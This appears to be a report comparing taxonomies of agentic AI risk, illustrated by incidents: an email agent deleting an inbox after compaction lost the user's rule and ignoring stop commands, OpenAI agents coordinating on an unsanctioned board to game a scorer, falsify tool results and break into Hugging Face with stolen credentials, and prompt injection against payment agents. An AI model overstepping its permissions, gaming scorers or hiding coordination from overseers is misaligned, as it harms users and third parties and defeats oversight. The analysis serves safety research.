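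These experiments undermine the idea that the tendency comes from the model alone. With the same model and the same planted text, changing the memory system raised the rate of harmful conduct from 8% to 21%. A defender of Stein's claim could reply that the model tends to follow stored preferences, and that the bad preference came from memory. That is fair, and Stein was writing about misalignment and mistakes rather than attacks. But memory is useful because the model follows stored preferences, so it would be odd to call that a bad tendency. The account should include what the agent remembers, alongside the model and the tools.

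### Inputs that add up

Harm can also build up within one session, even when no single input looks dangerous. For example, a supplier's first message to the payment agent might introduce a new colleague, Anna. A second message says that Anna now handles billing, and a later one mentions that the firm is changing banks. The last asks the agent to send the next payment to the account Anna gave. A filter that inspects the messages one at a time could pass them all, but the model works from the whole conversation, which has made paying a new account look routine.

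Stored entries can combine in the same way. Yang and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues on filters that check entries before an agent saves them. The filters accepted entries that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together. This build-up can also happen without an attacker, as Mythos 5's increasingly frequent bad arguments showed.

When a long session fills the context window, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the prompt, which can include rules the user gave at the start.

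### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, but the agent began deleting emails in bulk from her real inbox without asking.

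The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the conversation. Within about three minutes, Yue asked the agent what was going on, told it not to do it, and twice told it to stop, but it kept going. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. No attacker was involved. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction.

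Yue's diagnosis is plausible, but the public evidence does not settle it. The Daily Star also reports that the agent later said it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against her account, since Yue would have put the rule back into the context if she mentioned it in any later message. A bigger problem is that losing an old instruction does not explain why the agent carried on after she sent new ones. Perhaps the scaffold did not pass her messages to the model until it had finished a batch of work, but that is a guess. Either way, she had no working stop control outside the conversation.

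*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox and an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the approval rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in two (8%). Losing the rule made deletion much more likely, although the agent still deleted nothing in most of those sessions.

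### Would a better model have kept the emails?

In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), none of seven models broke a rule that was still visible in the full conversation. After one compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary, they broke it in 30% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. To test writing the summary separately from deciding what to do next, Chen had three of the models act on one another's summaries, with 15 trials of each combination. The table shows how often the agent broke a rule specific to the organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders.

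| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Averaged across the three agents, replacing GLM's summaries with DeepSeek's raised the rate from 9% to 60%. Averaged across the summaries, replacing Claude with DeepSeek as the agent raised it from 29% to 55%. Changing the summariser had about twice the effect of changing the agent in these comparisons, but both mattered, so Chen overstates the result by concluding that the failures follow the summariser and not the agent. Chen also deliberately kept the summaries very short, and longer ones preserved more of the rules.

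A better model could therefore have helped Yue as either the summariser or the agent. The summariser might have kept her instruction, and the agent might have asked before emptying an inbox even if it could no longer see her rule. But good values cannot fully replace a lost instruction. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of organisations' own rules by 50 percentage points, against 6 for matters such as revealing secrets, which models can be trained to refuse and often do refuse without a rule. Training cannot teach a model that a particular user wants to approve each deletion.

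More capable models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave several of the strongest models from early 2026 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction dropped about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. The models could recover their goal and progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions like Yue's, about how to work or what to leave alone, roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

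The scaffold can protect such instructions without changing the model. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each of the user's constraints into a separate list, which the scaffold added back after every compaction. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. In multiple-choice tests, models given the list chose the option that respected the constraint 93% to 96% of the time.

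That is a large improvement, but it still leaves a few failures in every hundred, and a single one can empty an inbox. When Wang and colleagues simply repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, their email agent still deleted messages without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. An account that could label emails for deletion but not delete them would have prevented all of those deletions. It would also have left the final deletion to Yue, as she had asked.

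## Risks from coordination among agents

Narrow permissions protect a company less well once it has several agents, because the agents' combined actions can cause damage even when each agent stays within its own limits. Suppose the company with the storage agent adds a second one and gives each agent a server to manage. Each agent may delete a file only if the other server holds a copy. If both agents check the same contract at the same moment, each finds the other's copy and deletes its own. The company loses the contract even though neither agent broke the rule, and a tester who ran either agent alone would have found nothing wrong.

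### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The lost contract is a case of miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people don't want them to. Two firms' purchasing agents are in conflict if each reserves every delivery slot it can find to keep the other from getting one. Two rival shops' pricing agents collude if they settle on the same high price. Aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict, because the users may want incompatible things.

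Two more risks concern what agents pass to one another. A cascading error is a mistake that later agents accept and build on. Misplaced trust means believing or obeying another agent's message more than its source deserves, as the procurement agent did when it took orders from a compromised tool. Some frameworks treat the links between agents as a source of risk in their own right. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents one such framework, from Singapore, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have a heading for "structural risks".

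Miscoordination and conflict are hard to distinguish in practice. In the experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents draw on a shared reserve to meet their own demand, and individually reasonable withdrawals leave too little for everyone later. The paper calls this miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues classify social dilemmas, in which individual and group interests diverge, as conflict. The classification matters because agents with a common goal mainly need better information about one another, while agents with rival goals also need a reason to hold back.

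Better communication can also backfire. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes games in which random noise sometimes flipped an agent's move from cooperating to defecting. When agents played in pairs, a message channel let honest agents signal their intentions and repair their reputations afterwards. But when the whole group shared the benefits regardless of who contributed, the same channel left cooperative agents more exposed to free-riders.

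### Teams of well-behaved agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model, on tasks that involved a trade-off with safety. The teams did worse on the safety goals in most of the tests, and the gap did not appear to narrow with more capable models. The researchers chose settings where earlier work had already shown a difference, so the result does not show how often ordinary teams go wrong.

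The researchers' explanation is that each agent stayed within its role, unlike a rogue agent, but no role included the overall safety goal. Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The researchers conclude that agents need to be aware of the safety goal and have the authority to pursue it. That advice is in tension with least privilege, because an agent with the authority to stop another agent's dangerous job can also stop a harmless one by mistake.

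*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by giving agents different roles in groups that pursued a business goal. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) argues that the constraints on individually aligned agents do not simply add together in a group, and cites research in *Science Advances* on agent populations that developed biases their members did not have individually. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore approve every agent and still miss failures that appear when they work together.

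### A chain of five agents

Ordinary mistakes also build up. Suppose five agents handle each invoice in turn. The first reads it, the second matches it to an order, the third converts the currency, the fourth assigns it to a budget and the fifth schedules the payment. Each agent passes on a wrong result 2% of the time, and nobody checks. If the errors are independent and no later agent repairs an earlier mistake, the chain is right only when all five agents are right:

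0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

The chain gets about 9.6% of invoices wrong, although every agent in it would pass a test that required 98% accuracy. With ten agents, it would get about 18% wrong.

An obvious remedy is to have a second agent do each step separately and to hold the invoice for human review if the two results differ. An error then gets through only if both agents make the same error. The table shows the outcomes if the second agent's errors are independent of the first's and if the second agent repeats half of the first's errors.

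| Invented example | Errors that get past each step | Invoices the chain gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second agent | 2% | 9.6% |
| Second agent repeats half the errors | 1% | 4.9% |
| Second agent's errors are independent | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The independent check removes nearly all the errors, and the correlated one removes only about half, at the same cost in computing.

Correlated failures are not always worse than independent ones. If all five agents failed on the same 2% of invoices, perhaps the ones with a smudged total, the unchecked chain would get only 2% wrong. But a company that relies on copies checking each other would never find those invoices.

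### Why a copy makes a poor checker

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the gaps and errors from its training. If the model misreads a certain date format, a second copy checking the first one's work will probably misread it too. Showing the second copy the first one's reasoning may weaken the check further, because it is the kind of reasoning the second copy would have produced itself.

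Similar agents can fail in the same way across a whole industry. Hammond and colleagues list these correlated failures among the risks of connecting agents in networks. If thousands of companies rent one model, a misleading document format could cause all their agents to fail in the same week.

Giving a checker different evidence from the original agent, such as the purchase order instead of the scanned invoice, can make their errors less alike. Using another developer's model as the checker should also help, though probably by less than the table's bottom row, since developers train on much of the same public text. Software that compares two amounts doesn't share a model's misconceptions, but it can only check what its programmer thought to compare.

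### The message board

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, with some of its usual safeguards off. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same internal service, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another there.

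In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main unsanctioned message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

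The problem began with tasks that probably had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the secret strings without breaking into anything.

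They could have submitted those strings and received full marks. But they had read a paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would search their records and reject any string they had obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up. The belief was reasonable, because the test's public code does include such a check, as a LessWrong reader pointed out in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. The belief may have spread as a cascading error, or many copies of one model may have read the same paper and made the same mistake.

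Some agents soon began organising the others. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left, and the recruiters pressed these agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Agents also invented rules for claiming jobs and vetoing one another's plans.

These rules often relied on misplaced trust. One agent proposed a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as consent. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

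### The motive for the attack

Wijk and colleagues infer that the attack grew out of the effort to fool the scorer. Agents hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of the 100. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they add that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help.

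The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent called it malicious and did not take part. Another noted that it was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

### What the investigators could examine

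The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

This is good evidence about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not run because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove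 non-public information from the published findings, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, the removals did not matter to their conclusions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were all small experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

The three investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might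 have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in Sol's analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. They report no comparison with an unrelated model, so Sol's leniency may have had nothing to do with being related to the attackers. Whatever the reason, the second check gave the investigators a worse account than the first did.

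### One bad tendency, or a product of the channel?

One reading of the incident is that shared training gave every agent the same bad tendency, and the board only gathered hundreds of examples of it in one place. OpenAI's review of its own training supports this. The training runs behind the research model had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems outside their tasks, and both became more common. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training reinforced this. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

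Individual agents had overstepped in similar ways before. In May, during training, an agent that could not find a file searched Hugging Face for it using someone else's access token, which had been exposed online. OpenAI mentions no encouragement from other agents in that case.

On the other reading, the channel led to behavior that no single agent would have shown. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They did not test this, but some of the experiments clearly required a group. To learn how scoring worked, an agent had to submit its answer and end its own run, leaving a script behind to report what happened, so only other agents could use the result. Participation in the attack also followed news on the board, rising quickly from about 20% of the established agents there to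 more than 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files.

Both readings predict the 90% figure, so it is not strong evidence of a shared tendency. Copies of one model that see the same post will probably react alike, whether the post shows them an opportunity they would have taken anyway or persuades them to do something new. The figure also covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never appeared there. Agents were more likely to appear if their task was hard and they had a large reasoning budget, so the model's weights alone do not explain which agents took part.

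The order of events suggests that both the agents' own tendency to cheat and the group's influence contributed to the harm. Agents with impossible tasks found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so the tendency came before the group. Each newcomer then received stolen credentials and a job there. Most of the harm may have come from the combination, as in the invented figures for the swap test.

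Events a week later suggest that misconduct can also pass between models. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator control of it. However, the two models may have had some of the same training, so a common tendency could also explain the misconduct.

### A test to separate the readings

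A swap test for this incident would have to cover the channel as well as the model. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that varied the channel. The agents had a shared place to store notes, but they were not told that others could read it or asked to collaborate. They succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 simulated worlds in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent instead had a private store that worked the same way, they succeeded jointly in 0 of 50 in both versions. This shows that agents will find and use a channel nobody told them about. But joint success naturally depends on contact, and the experiment did not measure whether contact makes an individual agent more willing to break rules.

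To test that, researchers could give the research model the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face. Some agents would have a shared store and others an identical private one. The researchers should count attempts to break into the imitation site rather than successes, because pooling work would make success more likely under either explanation. If about as many agents try with private stores, the model has the tendency and the board multiplied it. If the attempts almost disappear, the board caused the behavior. Repeating the experiment with a model that was never rewarded for improvised communication would show how much that part of the training mattered.

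A third group of agents should have private stores that already contain copies of the July messages, so that each agent reads the others' discoveries and encouragement without interacting with any live agents. If this group attacks as often as the agents with a shared store, reading the messages is enough to produce the attacks. Readiness to follow the messages would still be a tendency of the model, but developers would miss it whenever they tested an agent alone with an empty store.

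OpenAI's closest published experiment changed the scaffold and the standing instructions. In preliminary tests on the same kind of hacking exercise, switching to the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products could cut a model's rate of breaking into out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. A model's setup therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment did not measure how much the message board contributed. OpenAI would have to take the research model out of storage to measure that for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

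## Sorting by cause: an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims

Many frameworks sort incidents by cause, separating harm an attacker causes from harm that comes from a mistake or from the model's own aims. Responders need to categorize an incident on the day it happens, so people who write taxonomies can't wait for experimental evidence of what contributed to it. OpenAI, for example, would need an experiment to find out how much the message board contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

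### NIST's three classes

In its January 2026 request for information, NIST sets aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and divides the remaining risks into three classes:

1. **Attacks during training or use.** An attacker may poison the training data by adding harmful examples, or hide a prompt injection in a page the agent will read.
2. **Deliberately placed backdoors.** A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until the input contains a trigger its maker chose, such as an odd phrase.
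3. **Uncompromised models that still threaten security.** NIST's examples are specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

The last class breaks with NIST's earlier work. NIST (2025) arranged its taxonomy by the type of machine learning, the stage at which an attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The storage agent that deleted the backups does not fit that arrangement. Nobody wanted the backups gone, so there are no attacker's goals, capabilities or knowledge to record. Adding an entry for this case would not help, because most of its headings would be blank.

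Defences also have to be judged differently when there is no attacker. If a defence stops 99% of prompt injections, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If a defence stops 99% of an agent's accidental deletions, the other 1% still happen, but nobody is searching for ways to cause them.

That contrast weakens when the agent keeps trying, as OpenAI's agents did when they spent days trying to fool the scorer. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, as security engineers normally assume of intruders.

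NIST had trouble separating its classes from the start. The notice puts data poisoning with the attacks. A few days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary from the agency's AI centre, put it with the "insecure models", the class where the notice lists backdoors. Both placements make sense, since poisoning the training data is one way to create a backdoor. The notice sorts by what the attacker did, and the summary by the condition of the model the customer receives. A company that rents a model will probably find the summary's approach more useful, because it is unlikely to learn whether an outsider or one of the developer's own staff corrupted the training.

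A bigger problem is that NIST defines its new class mainly by the absence of a compromise. Its examples suggest a model with the wrong aims, but "uncompromised" also describes the model that misread the supplier's invoice, and perhaps the one that emptied Summer Yue's inbox. Both failures could happen without a bad tendency in the model. The class therefore separates attacks from everything else, but doesn't distinguish model-level misalignment from system-level risk.

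### The November 2026 draft

SP 2400-102, the draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy, is open for comment until 18 December 2026 and does not include the new class. Vassilev and colleagues again organise their hierarchy by the stage of attack and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, so harm without an attacker falls outside the draft's stated scope. One of the five authors works at AISI, which has spent much of the year investigating agents that misbehaved without an attacker, so the omission is more likely a choice of scope than an oversight.

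Agents get much more attention in the draft, but as targets. In its announcement, NIST describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems. An engineer who used the draft as a complete checklist would test whether hostile text can take over the storage agent, but might never test whether the agent deletes backups when a manager asks it to save money.

The draft's "SI systems" are what the 2025 edition called AI systems. Both abstracts state the aim of identifying challenges in the life cycle of these systems, with "SI" replacing "AI" in 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The change can mislead readers, because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while the draft's keywords include chatbots. Giella (2026)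 reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use "AI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

### Object or subject

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's May 2026 workshop, proposes sorting incidents into two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone compromises the AI's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Examples include prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI's use or failure causes harm in some other way. This category covers misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a bioweapon, and malfunction, which includes hallucinations, reward hacking and specification gaming.

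An incident's category determines which guidance responders will get. Raunak and Cihon planned one workstream to update existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. NIST's November bulletin on the workshop's findings keeps these two groups and adds "unintended actions" to the second.

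The proposal includes reward hacking, which the attack taxonomies leave out. But it puts a model that games its goal in the same category as a criminal who gives a model a harmful order. A provider can respond to the criminal by closing the account, but doing the same to the manager whose agent deleted the backups would accomplish nothing.

It also fits poorly with the January request, in which NIST counted specification gaming as a security risk because it can threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. In May, Raunak and Cihon put specification gaming among harms "aside from compromise of security properties". The deletion of the backups caused a loss of availability without an attacker. It fits the malfunction category only if "security properties" means those of the AI system, not the company's files. Raunak and Cihon probably meant that, since they describe the other category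 as AI under attack, but a responder in a hurry could easily take the phrase to include the files.

### A hijacked agent that harms someone else

Suppose the payment agent reads an invoice containing hidden instructions to email an attached file to every supplier in its address book. The agent sends the file, which is infected. One supplier opens it because it comes from a long-standing customer, and loses its ordering system for a week.

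The agent was attacked and then harmed the supplier. Since Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection under attacks, most responders would put the whole incident there. Yet the working definition of that category, which they took from an earlier government playbook, covers only the AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, and the information stored on them. The supplier's ordering system is none of these. The other category doesn't fit well either, because the harm began with a compromise. The supplier can treat its own loss as an ordinary cyberattack, but then two sets of responders are handling two incidents, and nothing in either category shows that they need each other's evidence.

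The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are clearer because they require a control incident to involve *uninstructed* actions, meaning ones that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed. Under a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection or an intentional backdoor count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. The infected emails are therefore only a cybersecurity incident.

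Sorting by cause gets harder if the agent does more than the attacker asked. For example, the mail server might block the infected file, and the agent might then find an administrator's password in a finance folder and use it to turn off the block. The hidden text contained instructions to send the emails but nothing about passwords. The agent arguably stole the password without being instructed to, so the case contains a control incident inside a hijack. To see this, an investigator has to recover the hidden text and compare it with the agent's actions, step by step.

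The attacker can also be another model. During AISI's July exercises, Mythos 5 tried a prompt injection on other AI coding assistants. If one of them had obeyed, the same injection would have been a cybersecurity incident for the owner of the hijacked assistant and a control incident for AISI.

OpenAI's message board raises a related problem, because many agents joined the attack after other agents recruited them. If a recruiter counts as an adversarial source, the recruits were following instructions and only the organisers were out of control. But the definition covers "one or more" agents, so it is better to treat the group as one source. Neither OpenAI nor an outsider instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

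In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece of 3 December, Parnes (2026) focuses on the company harmed by an agent and criticises a NIST playbook for leaving victims exposed. The playbook appears to be the October practices, which Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, also presents as guidance on rogue agents. The criticism is partly fair, because the practices are voluntary and NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The practices do, however, include opening a channel for operators to receive reports from affected third parties and coordinating with those parties.

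The supplier in the example cannot tell whether the agent that emailed it was hijacked or acting on its own. In both cases it needs a quick warning, a copy of the file and the times of the messages. Distinguishing instructed from uninstructed actions helps the operator repair its agent, but the distinction would be a poor reason to warn some victims and not others.

### DeepMind's four kinds of risk

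Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) deals with future systems at least as capable as skilled people. It divides the risks into four:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the AI do harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid, for example, might overload a line that it does not know needs repair.
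- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

These categories separate much of what NIST groups together. The misread invoice is a mistake, and a model that fakes an integrity check it knows the manager wanted is misaligned. The finer division is harder to apply because it depends on what the model knows, which is very hard to observe. In AISI's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated while attacking, which would make the attack a mistake, but it often recognised the harm when asked directly, which points to misalignment. AISI needed hundreds of replays before the evidence favoured misalignment.

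Hijacked agents are hard to classify here too. The person who hid text in the invoice meant harm, as in misuse, but was not the agent's user, who was the victim. Misuse is still the closest of the four categories if "user" includes anyone who manages to give the model instructions.

DeepMind also uses "structural" more narrowly than the Australian Signals Directorate, which applies the word to risks from the links within and between agents. The Directorate's heading would cover the case of the two storage agents that each deleted their copy of a contract. That loss is probably not structural in DeepMind's sense, because an engineer could have prevented it by changing one system so that a lock lets only one agent delete at a time.

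### The MIT repository's three questions

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes a different approach. Its researchers collected risks that other people had already described, 777 of them from 43 documents in the first edition, and coded each for three features:

- **Entity:** a human or an AI system causes the harm.
- **Intent:** the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
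- **Timing:** the harm occurs before or after deployment.

Each feature can also be coded as "other", when none of the other values fits or the description doesn't make clear which one does. By the end of 2025 the repository had grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents, still coded the same way.

The codes for entity and intent come close to reproducing DeepMind's categories, as the table shows with invented cases.

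| DeepMind's category | Nearest MIT codes | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Human, intentional | A spiteful employee tells the agent to destroy the backups |
| Misalignment | AI, intentional | The agent reports an integrity check that it knows it skipped |
| Mistakes | AI, unintentional | The agent deletes the only backups because a listing calls them duplicates |
| Structural risks | Often other | Every firm's agent cuts spare stock to match its rivals, and a strike leaves them all short |

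Coding the features separately lets a researcher record that an AI system caused the harm and leave the intent as "other", whereas DeepMind's scheme requires a choice between misalignment and a mistake.

But intent is hard to code for the agent that deleted the backups to save money. It expected the files to disappear, so a coder who describes the harm as "deleting files" would mark it as intentional. If the coder describes the harm as "destroying the only backups", the answer depends on whether the agent expected the company to lose its only means of recovery.

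Backdoors are hard to classify by timing. Someone may plant one during training that first causes harm two years after release. The coders could reasonably call it a post-deployment risk because the harm occurs then, but a developer trying to prevent backdoors needs to look at training.

### When nobody knows the cause

One objection to sorting by cause is that responders often don't know the cause when they have to classify an incident. When the infected emails go out, people first see a trusted agent using its own account to write to known suppliers. The invoice with the hidden text is one of hundreds the agent read that week. In the July 2026 cases, investigating the cause took far longer than a responder has. Anthropic retracted its explanation of its own models' conduct two months after giving it, and METR's investigators left OpenAI without learning how the tendency behind the attack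 on Hugging Face had arisen.

Even authors who describe risks in the abstract, and so can name any cause they like, often leave it out. In the first edition of the MIT repository, the researchers coded 35% of risks as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and the rest, more than a quarter, had no clear intent.

Remedies depend on the cause. DeepMind puts malicious users and misaligned models in separate risk categories because stopping them takes different measures. If the company mistakes a hijack for misalignment, it could rent a different model, which would then read the same invoice and send the same emails. Blaming an intruder for the model's own tendency is just as bad, because the company will change its passwords, find no intruder and switch the agent back on with the tendency unchanged.

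Some remedies work against more than one cause, so the choice of remedy depends less on the cause than the reply implies. DeepMind's own plan for misalignment combines training with monitoring and access controls, which are meant to limit the damage if the training fails. Narrow permissions would also have limited what the hijacked payment agent could do. The cause matters most when choosing repairs that work against only one cause, such as removing a hostile document or retraining a model.

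Responders can postpone deciding on the cause. In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to collect evidence and shut down the unwanted activity, then verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. The first two steps are necessary whatever the cause. The operator needs at least a provisional view of the cause before restarting the agent, and by then it can run a test.

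Suppose an agent has emailed a contract to a stranger. From past cases, the responder puts the chance of a prompt injection at 70% and the chance that the model tends to overshare at 30%. One document looks suspicious, so she removes it and reruns the job ten times with simulated tools. If the document was to blame, the agent should still leak the contract in only about 1% of reruns. If the model has the tendency, it should leak in about 20%. She sees no leaks, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, in the first case and 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.11, in the second. The chance of an injection becomes:

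(0.70 × 0.90) ÷ (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.11) ≈ 0.95

That is enough to justify removing the document and looking for copies of it. But the figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often a model with the tendency would overshare. If it would do so in only 2% of reruns, ten clean reruns are almost as likely with the tendency as without it, and the chance of an injection rises only from 70% to about 72%. She would need hundreds of reruns to rule out a tendency that rare. The test shows only that the document was necessary. The attack may also have needed a weakness in the model, such as following hidden text far more readily than its competitors do.

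The responder can delete the document and stop the agent from sending contracts outside the company that same afternoon, without knowing the cause. The developer's decision is harder because retraining a model is slow and expensive, and ten clean reruns at one customer are weak evidence about whether the model needs retraining.

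## Sorting by component: model, memory, tools and the whole system

Engineers can often tell which part of an agent system produced a bad action before they know why. For example, they may see from the logs that a false note came from memory but not learn for weeks who put it there. Several taxonomies therefore sort risks by component, which also lets a team review the risks of each part while still building the system. The four taxonomies compared here largely agree about memory poisoning but disagree about misalignment.

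### NVIDIA's four columns

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) comes from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI. Its table of risks has four columns, for tools, the model, memory and the system, and rates each risk as low, medium or high impact. The table lists memory poisoning as a medium-impact risk under memory, and poisoned messages and collusion between agents as high-impact risks under the system.

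Agent misalignment appears only under the system, with medium impact. Deception appears twice, with high impact under the model and medium impact under the system. Readers who think of misalignment as a tendency in the model's weights would expect it in the model column. The nine accompanying definitions don't explain the placement, because they all concern tools and the progress of actions.

Ghosh and colleagues write that "system risks are inclusive of model risks", so a risk they list under the system may still come from the model. They assume that someone has already tested the model alone, and they look for the risks that remain once it works inside a particular company's workflow. In their example of goal misalignment, an agent starts negotiating aggressively with suppliers and poses as a human without permission, which it could not do without a way to send messages.

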